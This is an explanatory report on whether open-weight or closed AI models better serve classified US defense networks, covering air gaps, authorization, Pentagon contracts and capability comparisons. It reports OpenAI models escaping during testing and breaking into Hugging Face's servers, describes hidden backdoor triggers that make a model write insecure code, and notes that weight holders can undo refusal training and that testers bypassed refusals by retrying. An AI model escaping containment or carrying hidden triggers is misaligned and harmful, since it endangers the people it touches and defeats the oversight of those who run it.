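# Closed AI models on classified government networks and the case for open weights in defense

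## What is said to make open-weight models better for defense?

An intelligence analyst who handles top-secret material works on a computer network with no connection to the internet. The analyst cannot use ChatGPT, Claude or any other commercial AI service there, because questions would have to cross public networks to reach the company's servers, and security rules forbid sending classified data that way. A language model can help with this work only if it runs on machines inside the protected network. Since at least 2024, supporters of open-weight AI models have argued that these models meet this need and that closed models do not. They also make arguments about who controls a model, who can adapt and examine it, where it can run and what it costs.

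### Models, networks and permissions

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable hardware and software. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter, subject to its license. Meta's Llama is an example. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, does not release the weights to the public and supplies the model as a service or under contract. "Open-weight" means less access than "open-source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can use and change the model but cannot rebuild it.

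An air gap is the separation of a computer network from the internet and from all less trusted networks. According to TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)*, people move data across one by copying it to a USB drive or similar device and carrying it over. A classified cloud is a set of data centers that a company such as Microsoft or Amazon runs only for secret or top-secret government work. A cloud for secret data must be a closed environment that connects only to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret-level network, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*.

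The Pentagon grades cloud security by Impact Level (IL). The Defense Information Systems Agency's rulebook, *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), assigns IL5 to sensitive unclassified data and IL6 to data classified up to secret. The official scale stops at IL6, and the rulebook leaves clouds above secret to the intelligence agencies. Officials also speak of IL7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a "semi-official" term for the most highly classified systems.

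Authorization is the government's formal decision to let a system handle data of a given sensitivity. For a commercial cloud service, DISA first judges whether it is secure enough for a given Impact Level. An official of the military organization that wants the service then accepts the risk to that organization's data. Government-owned cloud systems need authorization too, so using an open-weight model does not exempt anyone from the process.

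### Six claims and the people who make them

*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* is an early and full statement of the case for open models in defense. Masao Dahlgren of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, wrote it after two roundtables in the summer of 2024, with support from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic funder. California lawmakers were then considering limits on releasing open models, and Dahlgren wanted the Pentagon to work out what it stood to lose.

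Four more statements appeared within three weeks in the summer of 2026. James Marks, a retired major general who commanded the Army Intelligence Center, published a commentary in Fortune. Twenty-five companies and associations signed an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The Brookings Institution, another Washington research institute, published its statement in August, and a day later Cory Ondrejka wrote in the online magazine War on the Rocks. Several of these advocates stand to gain. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which builds planning software for military commands, and discloses a commercial interest in the access rules he proposes. The letter's signers include NVIDIA, which sells AI chips and publishes its own open models, and Reflection, a startup in the open-weight business.

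Between them they make six claims.

1. Open-weight models run in isolation, so no data leaves the user's network. CSIS counted worries about confidentiality among the main barriers to the Pentagon's use of generative AI, and saw a remedy in running models on the department's own machines. The Pentagon would also be spared certifying an outside developer before it set up an isolated copy. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, was blunter: "Classified and disconnected environments cannot call out to a commercial service." The seller's version is in NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, which announced that Palantir, a software contractor, would bring NVIDIA's Nemotron open models into air-gapped government systems.

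2. No supplier can withdraw, change or restrict an open-weight model once the user has a copy. Marks (2026), in *there's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*, warned that the providers of closed models can "modify algorithms, rewrite policies, or restrict access overnight without warning". No commander, he wrote, would accept a single point of failure like that in a weapon or a communications network. The signers of the industry letter worry about vendor lock-in, which is dependence on one supplier that is slow or costly to end. A senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, voiced a similar fear about Anthropic during the department's dispute with that company, according to Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026).

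A supplier can also restrict a model by training it to refuse certain requests. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped during testing and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its security staff wanted to use an AI system to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Closed commercial models blocked much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines, and Ondrejka reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. However, Hugging Face was an ordinary commercial customer, with no military contract to set special terms. Ondrejka also grants that the safeguards address a real danger, since the skill needed to reconstruct an exploit can also be used to build one.

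3. The user can fine-tune an open-weight model on secret data. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data to change what it knows or how it behaves. CSIS expected military models to need retuning with government data as conditions changed, and thought open models could serve specialized uses that closed developers neglect. NVIDIA adds a point about ownership: an agency that trains Nemotron on its own data keeps the resulting weights.

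EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells models for military use, fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records that other language models had generated from military documents and websites. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025) compares the fine-tuned model with GPT-5, then among the best closed models, on four sets of military questions at three settings of reasoning effort. The small model did better in three of the twelve comparisons and worse in two, and the other seven showed no statistically significant difference. Those seven are only weak evidence of parity. On the 142 cyber questions at the medium setting, for example, the small model's error rate was 39 percent higher than GPT-5's, but the test was too small to establish a difference. The company also built the tests itself and keeps them hidden, though it invites military staff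 and civil servants to audit them.

4. The user can inspect and test an open-weight model fully. Only the developer's own staff can examine the inner workings of a closed model, as Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) puts it, whereas anyone can scrutinize an open one. CSIS gave the engineering reason: to find out why a model failed, or how reliable it is, an evaluator often needs the weights. Dahlgren also expected many outside reviewers to catch vulnerabilities that one company would miss, as they do with open-source software. Marks and the signers of the industry letter repeat the argument. "Fully" is the doubtful word in it. An examiner who has the weights but not the training data can probe how the model behaves and still not know what it learned from.

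5. Open-weight models run on small hardware in the field. Engineers call such hardware "the edge": laptops, phones, vehicles and drones, as opposed to data centers. FitzGerald and colleagues reason that an enemy can destroy either the data center or the link to it. A speaker for Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, made the same case in Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025): against an opponent skilled in electronic warfare, a unit may be unable to radio back to its own operations center. Brookings adds the matter of delay. A few tens of milliseconds for the trip to a data center and back do no harm in an office, but a search and rescue drone cannot wait that long.

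Sherman Williams, an investor in defense startups, told Defense One that a model "85% as capable" that works on a failing network is better than GPT-5 in a data center nobody can reach. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security lead, said the company's Pentagon contract limits it to cloud deployment. She presented this limit as a safeguard that keeps the models out of weapons and sensors.

6. Open weights widen competition and lower cost. Training a leading model takes so much money that the industry tends toward a few large firms. CSIS argued that open models would let many contractors compete to adapt and maintain the same system, and drew a comparison with aircraft. When the Army chose its next assault aircraft, it turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because the bidder had not fully met the requirements for open design, and picked a company that handed over the technical data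 needed for maintenance. Weights, on this view, are the technical data of an AI system.

Pentagon officials have since taken up part of the argument. Michael told CNBC in May 2026 that the department had signed up open-source suppliers, "a new effort here", to get "diversity of supply", Breaking Defense reported. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, chief AI officer at Cyber Command, says in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that the command is building systems that can swap one model for another, even for "an open-source made-in-China model". The advocates offer more reasoning than figures on cost. Brookings expects open models to be cheaper over the long run than continually paying a closed provider, and NVIDIA and its co-signers would reserve the most expensive models for the hardest problems. CSIS had no estimate of what the Pentagon would save and called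 for one.

### The assumption that closed models exist only online

Much of this reasoning assumes that a customer can reach a closed model only over the internet, but closed models now also run on classified clouds, which have no link to it. By May 2026 the Pentagon had cleared several for both secret and higher networks. In 2024 CSIS wrote that the developers of models such as GPT-4 and Claude allowed access only through their own programming interfaces, which a customer's software uses to send requests to the developer's service. Two years later Brookings still wrote, "Closed AI systems are run on the cloud." That is true as far as it goes, but "cloud" includes classified clouds.

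The isolation claim (1) depends most heavily on the assumption. If a closed model can run inside the protected network, the analyst's predicament no longer distinguishes closed models from open ones, although the point about certifying an outside developer still holds. The claim about secret data (3) depends partly on the same assumption. Nobody may upload secret files to a commercial service for training, but once a closed model is inside the network, training it on those files depends on whether its developer permits the training and helps with it.

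Marks's description of overnight changes (2) also assumes that the supplier has a live connection to the servers. But it rests on a broader advantage of open weights, which is that someone who has a copy can keep running it whatever the developer later decides. Independent inspection (4) and competition among firms that adapt the same model (6) also follow from publishing the weights, regardless of where closed models run.

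Field use (5) does not fit neatly into either group. A classified cloud is still a data center, and a jammed radio link cuts a unit off from it just as it would from a commercial one, so the claim does not depend on closed models being on the internet. It does depend on the open model being small, which not all open models are. Among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others. The largest open models need their own server hardware.

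### The case for closed models

People who prefer closed models for defense first point to their capability. OpenAI, explaining its agreement with the Pentagon, wrote that the military "absolutely needs strong AI models". The strongest models have usually been closed. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap has since narrowed in some areas. Marks says Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rivals the leading American models at one kind of programming. But Williams, who invests in companies that build on open models, concedes that no startup will beat the large developers on tests of reasoning.

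OpenAI promised to provide the Pentagon with security-cleared engineers who would work alongside government staff, and with cleared safety researchers. Downloaded weights don't come with these people, so the department must hire them or pay a contractor. Brookings argues for open weights but says closed providers have a strong incentive to keep their products up to date and within carefully built limits. Özcan and colleagues warn that fine-tuning an open model can accidentally weaken its safeguards, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

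Ondrejka writes that the best open models are increasingly Chinese, and he wants the US government to fund American ones. Until those catch up, a command that insists on both open weights and top performance may have to consider a Chinese model, a problem that buyers of American closed models don't have.

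## How did closed models reach secret and top-secret networks?

A developer can keep its weights unpublished and still supply a copy of the model for a network with no internet connection. OpenAI's models reached classified networks through Microsoft, which runs classified clouds. Anthropic had no such cloud, so it supplied its models through Palantir's software on Amazon's servers.

### From the developer to the network

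The fullest public description of the process came out of a lawsuit. Anthropic sued the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, for declaring the company a supply chain risk in early 2026. That August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) set out the undisputed facts. Anthropic supplied the evidence about delivery. The government offered no rebuttal, though it had good reason to contest that evidence because it had accused the company of being able to tamper with a running model.

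Anthropic first provides a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test the model's security and evaluate how it behaves. Evaluators give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this work and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. After approval, the model runs as a fixed copy that does not change with use. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

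To update a model on a classified network, Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it entirely, hand it over and wait while the cloud provider and the Pentagon test it. A software company can fix an ordinary program with a patch that changes a few files. The classified network therefore gets improvements only when a new model is delivered, and between deliveries its model can fall behind the public one.

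A fixed model also lacks the classified information an analyst wants to ask about. The software around it supplies it by looking up documents, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes an analyst who asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The software searches the classified reports this analyst is allowed to read and passes the relevant ones to the model with the question. Many such systems erase the exchange when the session ends. Because the model never trains on the reports, it cannot repeat them to someone without clearance. Palantir and several smaller companies sell such software. The founder of Ask Sage, one of the smaller companies, told German that the market was worth about $2 billion.

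### Microsoft's classified clouds

On May 7, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had placed GPT-4 in the top-secret version of Azure, its cloud service. The company had worked on this for about 18 months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Microsoft deploys air-gapped AI for classified defense, intelligence customers* (2024). The government had a separate copy of the model.

However, officials could not yet use it for real work. DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) reported that William Chappell, a chief technology officer at Microsoft, declined to predict when the government would accredit the system. GPT-4 was limited to testing until the following January, according to DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use*.

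On January 16, 2025, Microsoft announced that Azure OpenAI had been authorized for its top-secret cloud. Microsoft supplies OpenAI's models, including GPT-4o, through this service. The authorization followed Intelligence Community Directive 503, the intelligence agencies' rule for approving computer systems. Microsoft promised in *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) that prompts and answers stay inside that cloud and that OpenAI has no access to them.

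The same batch of 26 products included Azure Machine Learning, which customers can use to run open-weight models. So in Microsoft's top-secret cloud, the services for open and closed models were authorized at the same time. An agency could have run an open-weight model earlier on its own authorized machines.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) cleared Azure OpenAI for IL6 in early February 2025. Microsoft announced the clearance in April, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations*. By then, the service was authorized for every level of government data. On January 15, 2026, Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* announced that GPT-5.2, a much newer model, was available in both the secret and the top-secret cloud.

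| Model | Public release | Arrival in a classified Azure cloud | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | May 7, 2024 (testing only) | about 14 months |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | January 16, 2025 (authorized) | about 8 months |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | January 15, 2026 (available) | 5 weeks |

The delay shrank even more than these figures show, because agencies couldn't use GPT-4 for real work until January 2025, 22 months after its release. Part of the reduction was a one-time gain, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o had to wait for the government to authorize the service itself, while GPT-5.2 was added to a service that was already authorized. Microsoft also says it sped up the release because government customers had asked for faster access.

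A network that receives a model quickly can still fall behind afterwards. In September 2026 Microsoft brought three GPT-5.6 models to Azure Government, its cloud for unclassified government work, but Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) does not mention the secret or top-secret clouds. A product roadmap by Sanfilippo (2024), an analyst who follows Microsoft, still listed GPT-5.2 for those two clouds in its August 2026 update. Unless Microsoft had added a newer model without announcing it, its classified customers were by then using a model about nine months old.

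### Claude, Palantir and Amazon

Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced their partnership on November 7, 2024. Palantir already sold data-analysis software to military and intelligence agencies. It now offered the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside that software, running on Amazon's cloud, according to TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024). Palantir had an accredited IL6 environment, and OODA Loop reported that month that customers could use Claude there. DISA cleared Azure OpenAI for secret data about three months later.

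Anthropic thus reached classified networks through its partner's accreditation. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that companies familiar with the government's complex contracting rules had an advantage. Claude's own cloud authorization came later. According to the District Court, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, authorized Claude for unclassified work up to IL5 in June 2025. By then Claude had been available in Palantir's secret-level environment for seven months.

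Anthropic also needed a facility clearance, which lets a firm support classified projects. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted the company for 18 months before granting it one at the Top Secret level. Computer systems require separate authorization.

In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, models that Anthropic built for national security customers, again through partners' platforms. Anthropic announced them in June. The company used feedback from government users and aimed to improve the models' understanding of intelligence and defense documents, languages and dialects that matter to security agencies, and cybersecurity data. Anthropic says the models also refuse less often than its public ones when a user gives them classified material. Only people who work in classified environments can use them. Evidently a customer can get a closed model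 adapted to its work without altering the weights itself, if the developer is willing to adapt it.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive describes the company as the first developer of leading models to deploy them on the government's classified networks (Amodei, 2026). The statement does not mention that Microsoft had put GPT-4 in its top-secret cloud six months before the Palantir announcement. But Microsoft, rather than GPT-4's developer, put it there, and only for testing. If "deploy" means using a model for actual work, the public dates support Amodei's claim.

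### The prototype contracts of July 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Each contract allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million but did not commit it to spending that amount. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps toward a goal. The office's announcement did not mention classified networks. Anthropic said its agreement ran for two years and provided for working prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data.

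More of the terms emerged in 2026, when the news site The Intercept sued for the contracts and obtained over 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to warfighting. They also agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The Pentagon could give the companies test data and briefings on its missions, threats and plans. The companies would comment on its AI strategy, brief it on their models' performance and the technology's direction, and forecast the risks of future models. Engineers and policy staff from each company would join Pentagon officials in tabletop exercises, which are rehearsals of imagined crises. Later amendments added more work, but the government blacked out the descriptions.

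Two of the documents suggest that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimize its model's refusals. Both parties told The Intercept that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

Claude was already on classified networks through Palantir before these contracts, and the other three developers needed further agreements to get there, which they reached in 2026. The Intercept reports that prototypes from the contracts became the basis for the tools now on those networks.

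GenAI.mil, a chatbot platform that the Pentagon opened to its staff in December 2025, is separate from the classified work, but the two are easy to confuse because officials planned to offer models from the same four companies on it. The platform started with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), while the dispute with Anthropic kept Claude off. GenAI.mil had more than 1.3 million users in its first five months, but it operates at IL5, so users may not enter anything secret.

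### Authorized but not in use

By mid-February 2026, OpenAI's models had been authorized for top-secret work for 13 months, and GPT-5.2 had been on both of Microsoft's classified clouds for a month. Yet at that time Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) described Claude as the only AI model available in the military's classified systems. Three days later, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) repeated this and listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as available in unclassified systems.

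Authorization only permits a model's use. A military organization still has to give its own approval, buy the service and connect the model to the software its people use. Much of the Pentagon's classified AI work ran on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and battlefield data, and Maven used Claude. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, citing The New York Times, reported that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. A model on Microsoft's servers would not automatically have been available to people whose software ran on Amazon's.

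OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had not sought a contract for classified deployment earlier because it did not consider its safeguards ready.

"Only" may still be too strong. Intelligence agencies could buy OpenAI's models from Microsoft, and German wrote more cautiously that Claude was "among the only" language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, later conceded that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", which supports Axios' description for the systems the military used.

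### The agreements of 2026

The dispute with Anthropic, which wanted contractual limits on how the military used Claude, pushed the Pentagon to bring in other suppliers. OpenAI's July contract was amended to cover classified networks on February 27, 2026, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work within military commands, including those in a theater of operations, to help staff install and use the system. The Intercept found that the government had redacted all of a section headed "System Oversight." The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government has yet to release their contracts for classified networks, so its absence is weak evidence that their terms differ.

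OpenAI says it plans to run its own safeguards around the model and keep updating its classifiers, which are programs that check a model's use for prohibited activity. On an isolated network, this presumably requires staff with clearance working inside it. Anthropic has no access to its models once they are deployed, according to the account that emerged in its lawsuit. A developer's continuing involvement with a closed model on a classified network can therefore vary with the contract.

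The agreement excluded the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, and OpenAI said that serving them would require a new agreement. In March, OpenAI signed another deal to sell its models to defense and other government agencies through Amazon's cloud, for classified and unclassified work, Reuters reported. The deal let OpenAI offer its models on the same cloud where Claude had been running.

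On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements to deploy AI on its classified networks with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which had acquired xAI and with it Grok. It added Oracle a few hours later. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle supply the clouds that host other companies' models, while NVIDIA and Reflection brought open-weight models rather than closed ones.

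The War Department release did not establish that all eight companies' systems were authorized. It promised only that the companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" at IL6 and IL7. Breaking Defense reported that the companies' AI was "now approved" for both levels. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) found it unclear whether all eight had full authorization or whether some were still on an accelerated path toward it, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies had contracts while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available. The release is therefore good evidence that eight companies had agreed to supply classified networks, but not that any particular model was running on them that day.

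Evidence of actual use came in September, when Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved from Claude to other suppliers' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the work on Maven had moved months earlier. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either, but he was defending the decision to drop Claude and gave no test results.

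## Which open-weight advantages does an isolated closed model match?

A closed model on an isolated network keeps data in as well as an open-weight model does. But its users have less freedom to retrain it, cannot examine its weights and, at least under OpenAI's terms, cannot take it into the field. Which kind is more capable depends partly on how recently the network received a new closed model.

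### Isolation

To run a model, a program loads its weights, computes an answer to each prompt and returns it to the user. Whether a prompt leaks depends on that program and the network around it. An air gap therefore blocks leaks from GPT-4o as well as from Llama, even though the public can download only Llama's weights.

Microsoft promises its top-secret customers that other customers cannot see their prompts, answers, training data or embeddings, which are the numerical summaries of documents that search software uses. It also says it does not use this material to improve its own products. These are a supplier's assurances, but the air gap itself enforces the most important one, that data does not reach OpenAI, because there is no connection to carry it.

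The customer still has to trust the cloud operator. Microsoft's or Amazon's staff maintain the servers, and a careless or dishonest administrator could expose what is on them. An agency that runs an open-weight model on the same cloud depends on the same people, and can avoid them only by running the model on its own machines, as CSIS proposed. The closed models described so far all reached classified networks through a company's cloud, so an agency that wants to avoid cloud companies has good reason to choose open weights.

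OpenAI says the safeguards under its 2026 agreement will let it "independently verify" that the military respects the company's limits. To do so, the company must learn something about how the military uses the model, and it has not published what its staff can see. The data may never leave the network, but a supplier's employees could still find out about the work done there, whereas an open-weight model can run without such a supplier.

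### Adaptation

A closed developer will sometimes make the change a customer wants. Anthropic, for example, trained Claude Gov to refuse less often when users give it classified material. A disputed document from OpenAI's contract suggests what happens when the developer objects to a change.

An updated version of the 2025 contract, numbered P00003, calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Both OpenAI and the Pentagon call this document a draft. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording, OpenAI rejected it, and the department removed it before the two sides signed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 in a second document, which both parties signed on February 6, 2026.

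There are reasons to doubt that account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

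Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the full final contract. On either account, though, the Pentagon wanted a model that refused less and needed OpenAI's consent to get one. If OpenAI's account is right, the company declined, which would fit its public position that it is unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

The Pentagon would not have had to ask if it had been using an open-weight model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, compared open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It reported that people who have a model's weights can often easily reverse its training to refuse. They don't always need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers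 got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

An agency can train and run open-source models in both Microsoft's secret and top-secret clouds, according to Phillips (2025) in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*. Microsoft may also let customers fine-tune OpenAI's models there. Its January 2025 announcement says that customers' data will not be used for fine-tuning "unless you chose to fine-tune models with your own training data". But that line comes from a list of privacy promises, and the announcement does not name any OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune in the top-secret cloud. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through such a service can use the altered model but cannot move its weights to another supplier.

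Closed developers might also train their models on classified data. The Intercept found that in its 2025 contracts with four of them, the Pentagon anticipated "iterative refinement" of their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, though that phrase does not specify classified data. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported a more definite plan, which beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes at length. The Pentagon was discussing secure data centers where companies would train military versions of their models on classified material. The department would own the data, and company employees with the right clearance might see it in rare cases.

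The Decoder notes that closed models had until then been allowed to process classified data but not to be trained on it, and that the Pentagon planned to test the models on unclassified data first. There is no public sign that training on classified data has begun.

A model trained on classified data, whether closed or open-weight, might repeat it to a user without clearance, a risk that retrieval avoids. However, an agency that fine-tunes an open-weight model itself need not show the data to a supplier's staff, and it keeps the resulting weights. The reported plan specifies who owns the data but not who would own a closed model trained on it.

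### Inspection

Evaluators can learn a lot about a model without its weights. AISI gave closed and open models the same hacking tasks and counted their successes, which required only the models' outputs. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test closed models in a similar way before approving them.

Possession of the weights allows several further kinds of examination:

- An evaluator can record the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt, and look for patterns that accompany a particular behavior, such as giving a false answer.
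- The evaluator can then change or switch off the parts involved. If the behavior changes too, those parts probably help to cause it.
- The evaluator can calculate how small changes to a prompt would shift the answer, and use this to search for prompts that make the model fail. Without the weights, testers have to find such prompts largely by trial and error.
- Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that the model's refusals hide.

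AISI says that some safety research requires access to weights, including part of the work of its own Model Transparency team.

None of this is enough to understand how a model works. An engineer can trace an ordinary program's behavior to specific instructions and read them, but a model's behavior comes from billions of unlabeled numbers acting together. Evaluators have to run experiments to work out what groups of these numbers do, and they usually explain only a small part of the model.

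Someone can secretly train a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Testers who never try the phrase will see nothing wrong. Having the weights gives them better ways to look for the trigger, but no known method is guaranteed to find it. This matters for defense because many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and the Pentagon could study one for months and still not be able to rule out a hidden trigger.

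Closed models require trust in the developer, because only the developer can examine the weights. In the 2025 contracts, the government also asks the developers to forecast the dangers of their own future models, on the grounds that they have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far offer little evidence and that reporting on their own products is a conflict of interest. She wants independent assessments instead.

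Open weights would let the Pentagon hire any evaluator it chose. A closed developer could offer something close to this by giving a few cleared examiners access to its weights. OpenAI's published terms do not mention such access, and the government has redacted much of the contracts.

### Field use

A unit that loses its link to the data center could keep using a closed model only if it had a copy on its own machines. OpenAI's published terms rule that out by limiting its closed models to the cloud and excluding edge devices by name. The contract clauses OpenAI quotes do not contain this limit, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the agreement itself allows deployment only in "cloud networks".

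OpenAI chose this limit, and another developer could agree to put a closed model on a ship or truck. That developer would risk losing valuable weights if an enemy captured the machine. An open-weight model has no secret weights to lose, unless the military has fine-tuned it on classified data.

OpenAI also publishes open-weight models, called gpt-oss, which anyone can run on their own machines. The cloud-only limit on its closed models does not apply to gpt-oss, so a military contractor can put it on a laptop or a vehicle. WIRED reported in November 2025 that several contractors were testing gpt-oss for military use. One was Lilt, a translation company that helps the military analyze foreign intelligence. Its software has to run on government servers without an internet connection. The contractors were glad to have an OpenAI model they could run offline, but found that it trailed competing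 models in some of the abilities they wanted. For example, gpt-oss handles only text, while intelligence often arrives as images or recordings.

Whether a machine can run a model depends mainly on its memory. The smaller gpt-oss model, which EdgeRunner AI adapted for military questions, has about 21 billion weights. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, and at that size the model would take up 42 gigabytes, more memory than most laptops have. OpenAI stores most of the weights in about four bits each, which shrinks the file to roughly 14 gigabytes. The model also needs some memory for the text it is processing, and 16 gigabytes is just enough for both.

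The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion weights and needs a data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes at four bits each. That is more than six such chips can hold. A server that size could fit on a ship but not in a backpack. The open models that fit on a soldier's laptop are much smaller than the ones that compete with the best closed models.

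### Capability and cost

AISI's 2026 comparison is the most recent official measurement of how far open models trail closed ones, but it covers only hacking skills. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also had the models attack simulated computer networks. One of these imitates a company with about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack.

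The best open model in the comparison was GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. On the short tasks it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In the simulated company network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

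The lag could grow again. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The Decoder reported that AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. In December 2025, AISI put the lag in general AI abilities at four to eight months, based on other organizations' data.

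Closed models lose part of this lead on their way to classified networks. GPT-5.2 was probably still well ahead of any open model when it reached Microsoft's classified clouds, five weeks after its public release. But if Microsoft had added nothing newer by September, the model on those clouds was about nine months old. The best public open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, at least in hacking. An agency that could approve an open model within two to five months of its release would by then have had one about as good as GPT-5.2, or better.

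That estimate is rough, because it applies a lag in hacking skill to all kinds of work and assumes that the agency would accept a Chinese model. The approval time is also uncertain. Even for unclassified work, an OpenAI product went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it in August 2026 (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The estimate also doesn't apply to every classified network. Michael's remark that Maven's users liked the "newer versions" of ChatGPT suggests that some of them had newer models.

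On price, AISI found a clear advantage for open models:

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One long run in a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| The same | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Average short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| The same | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

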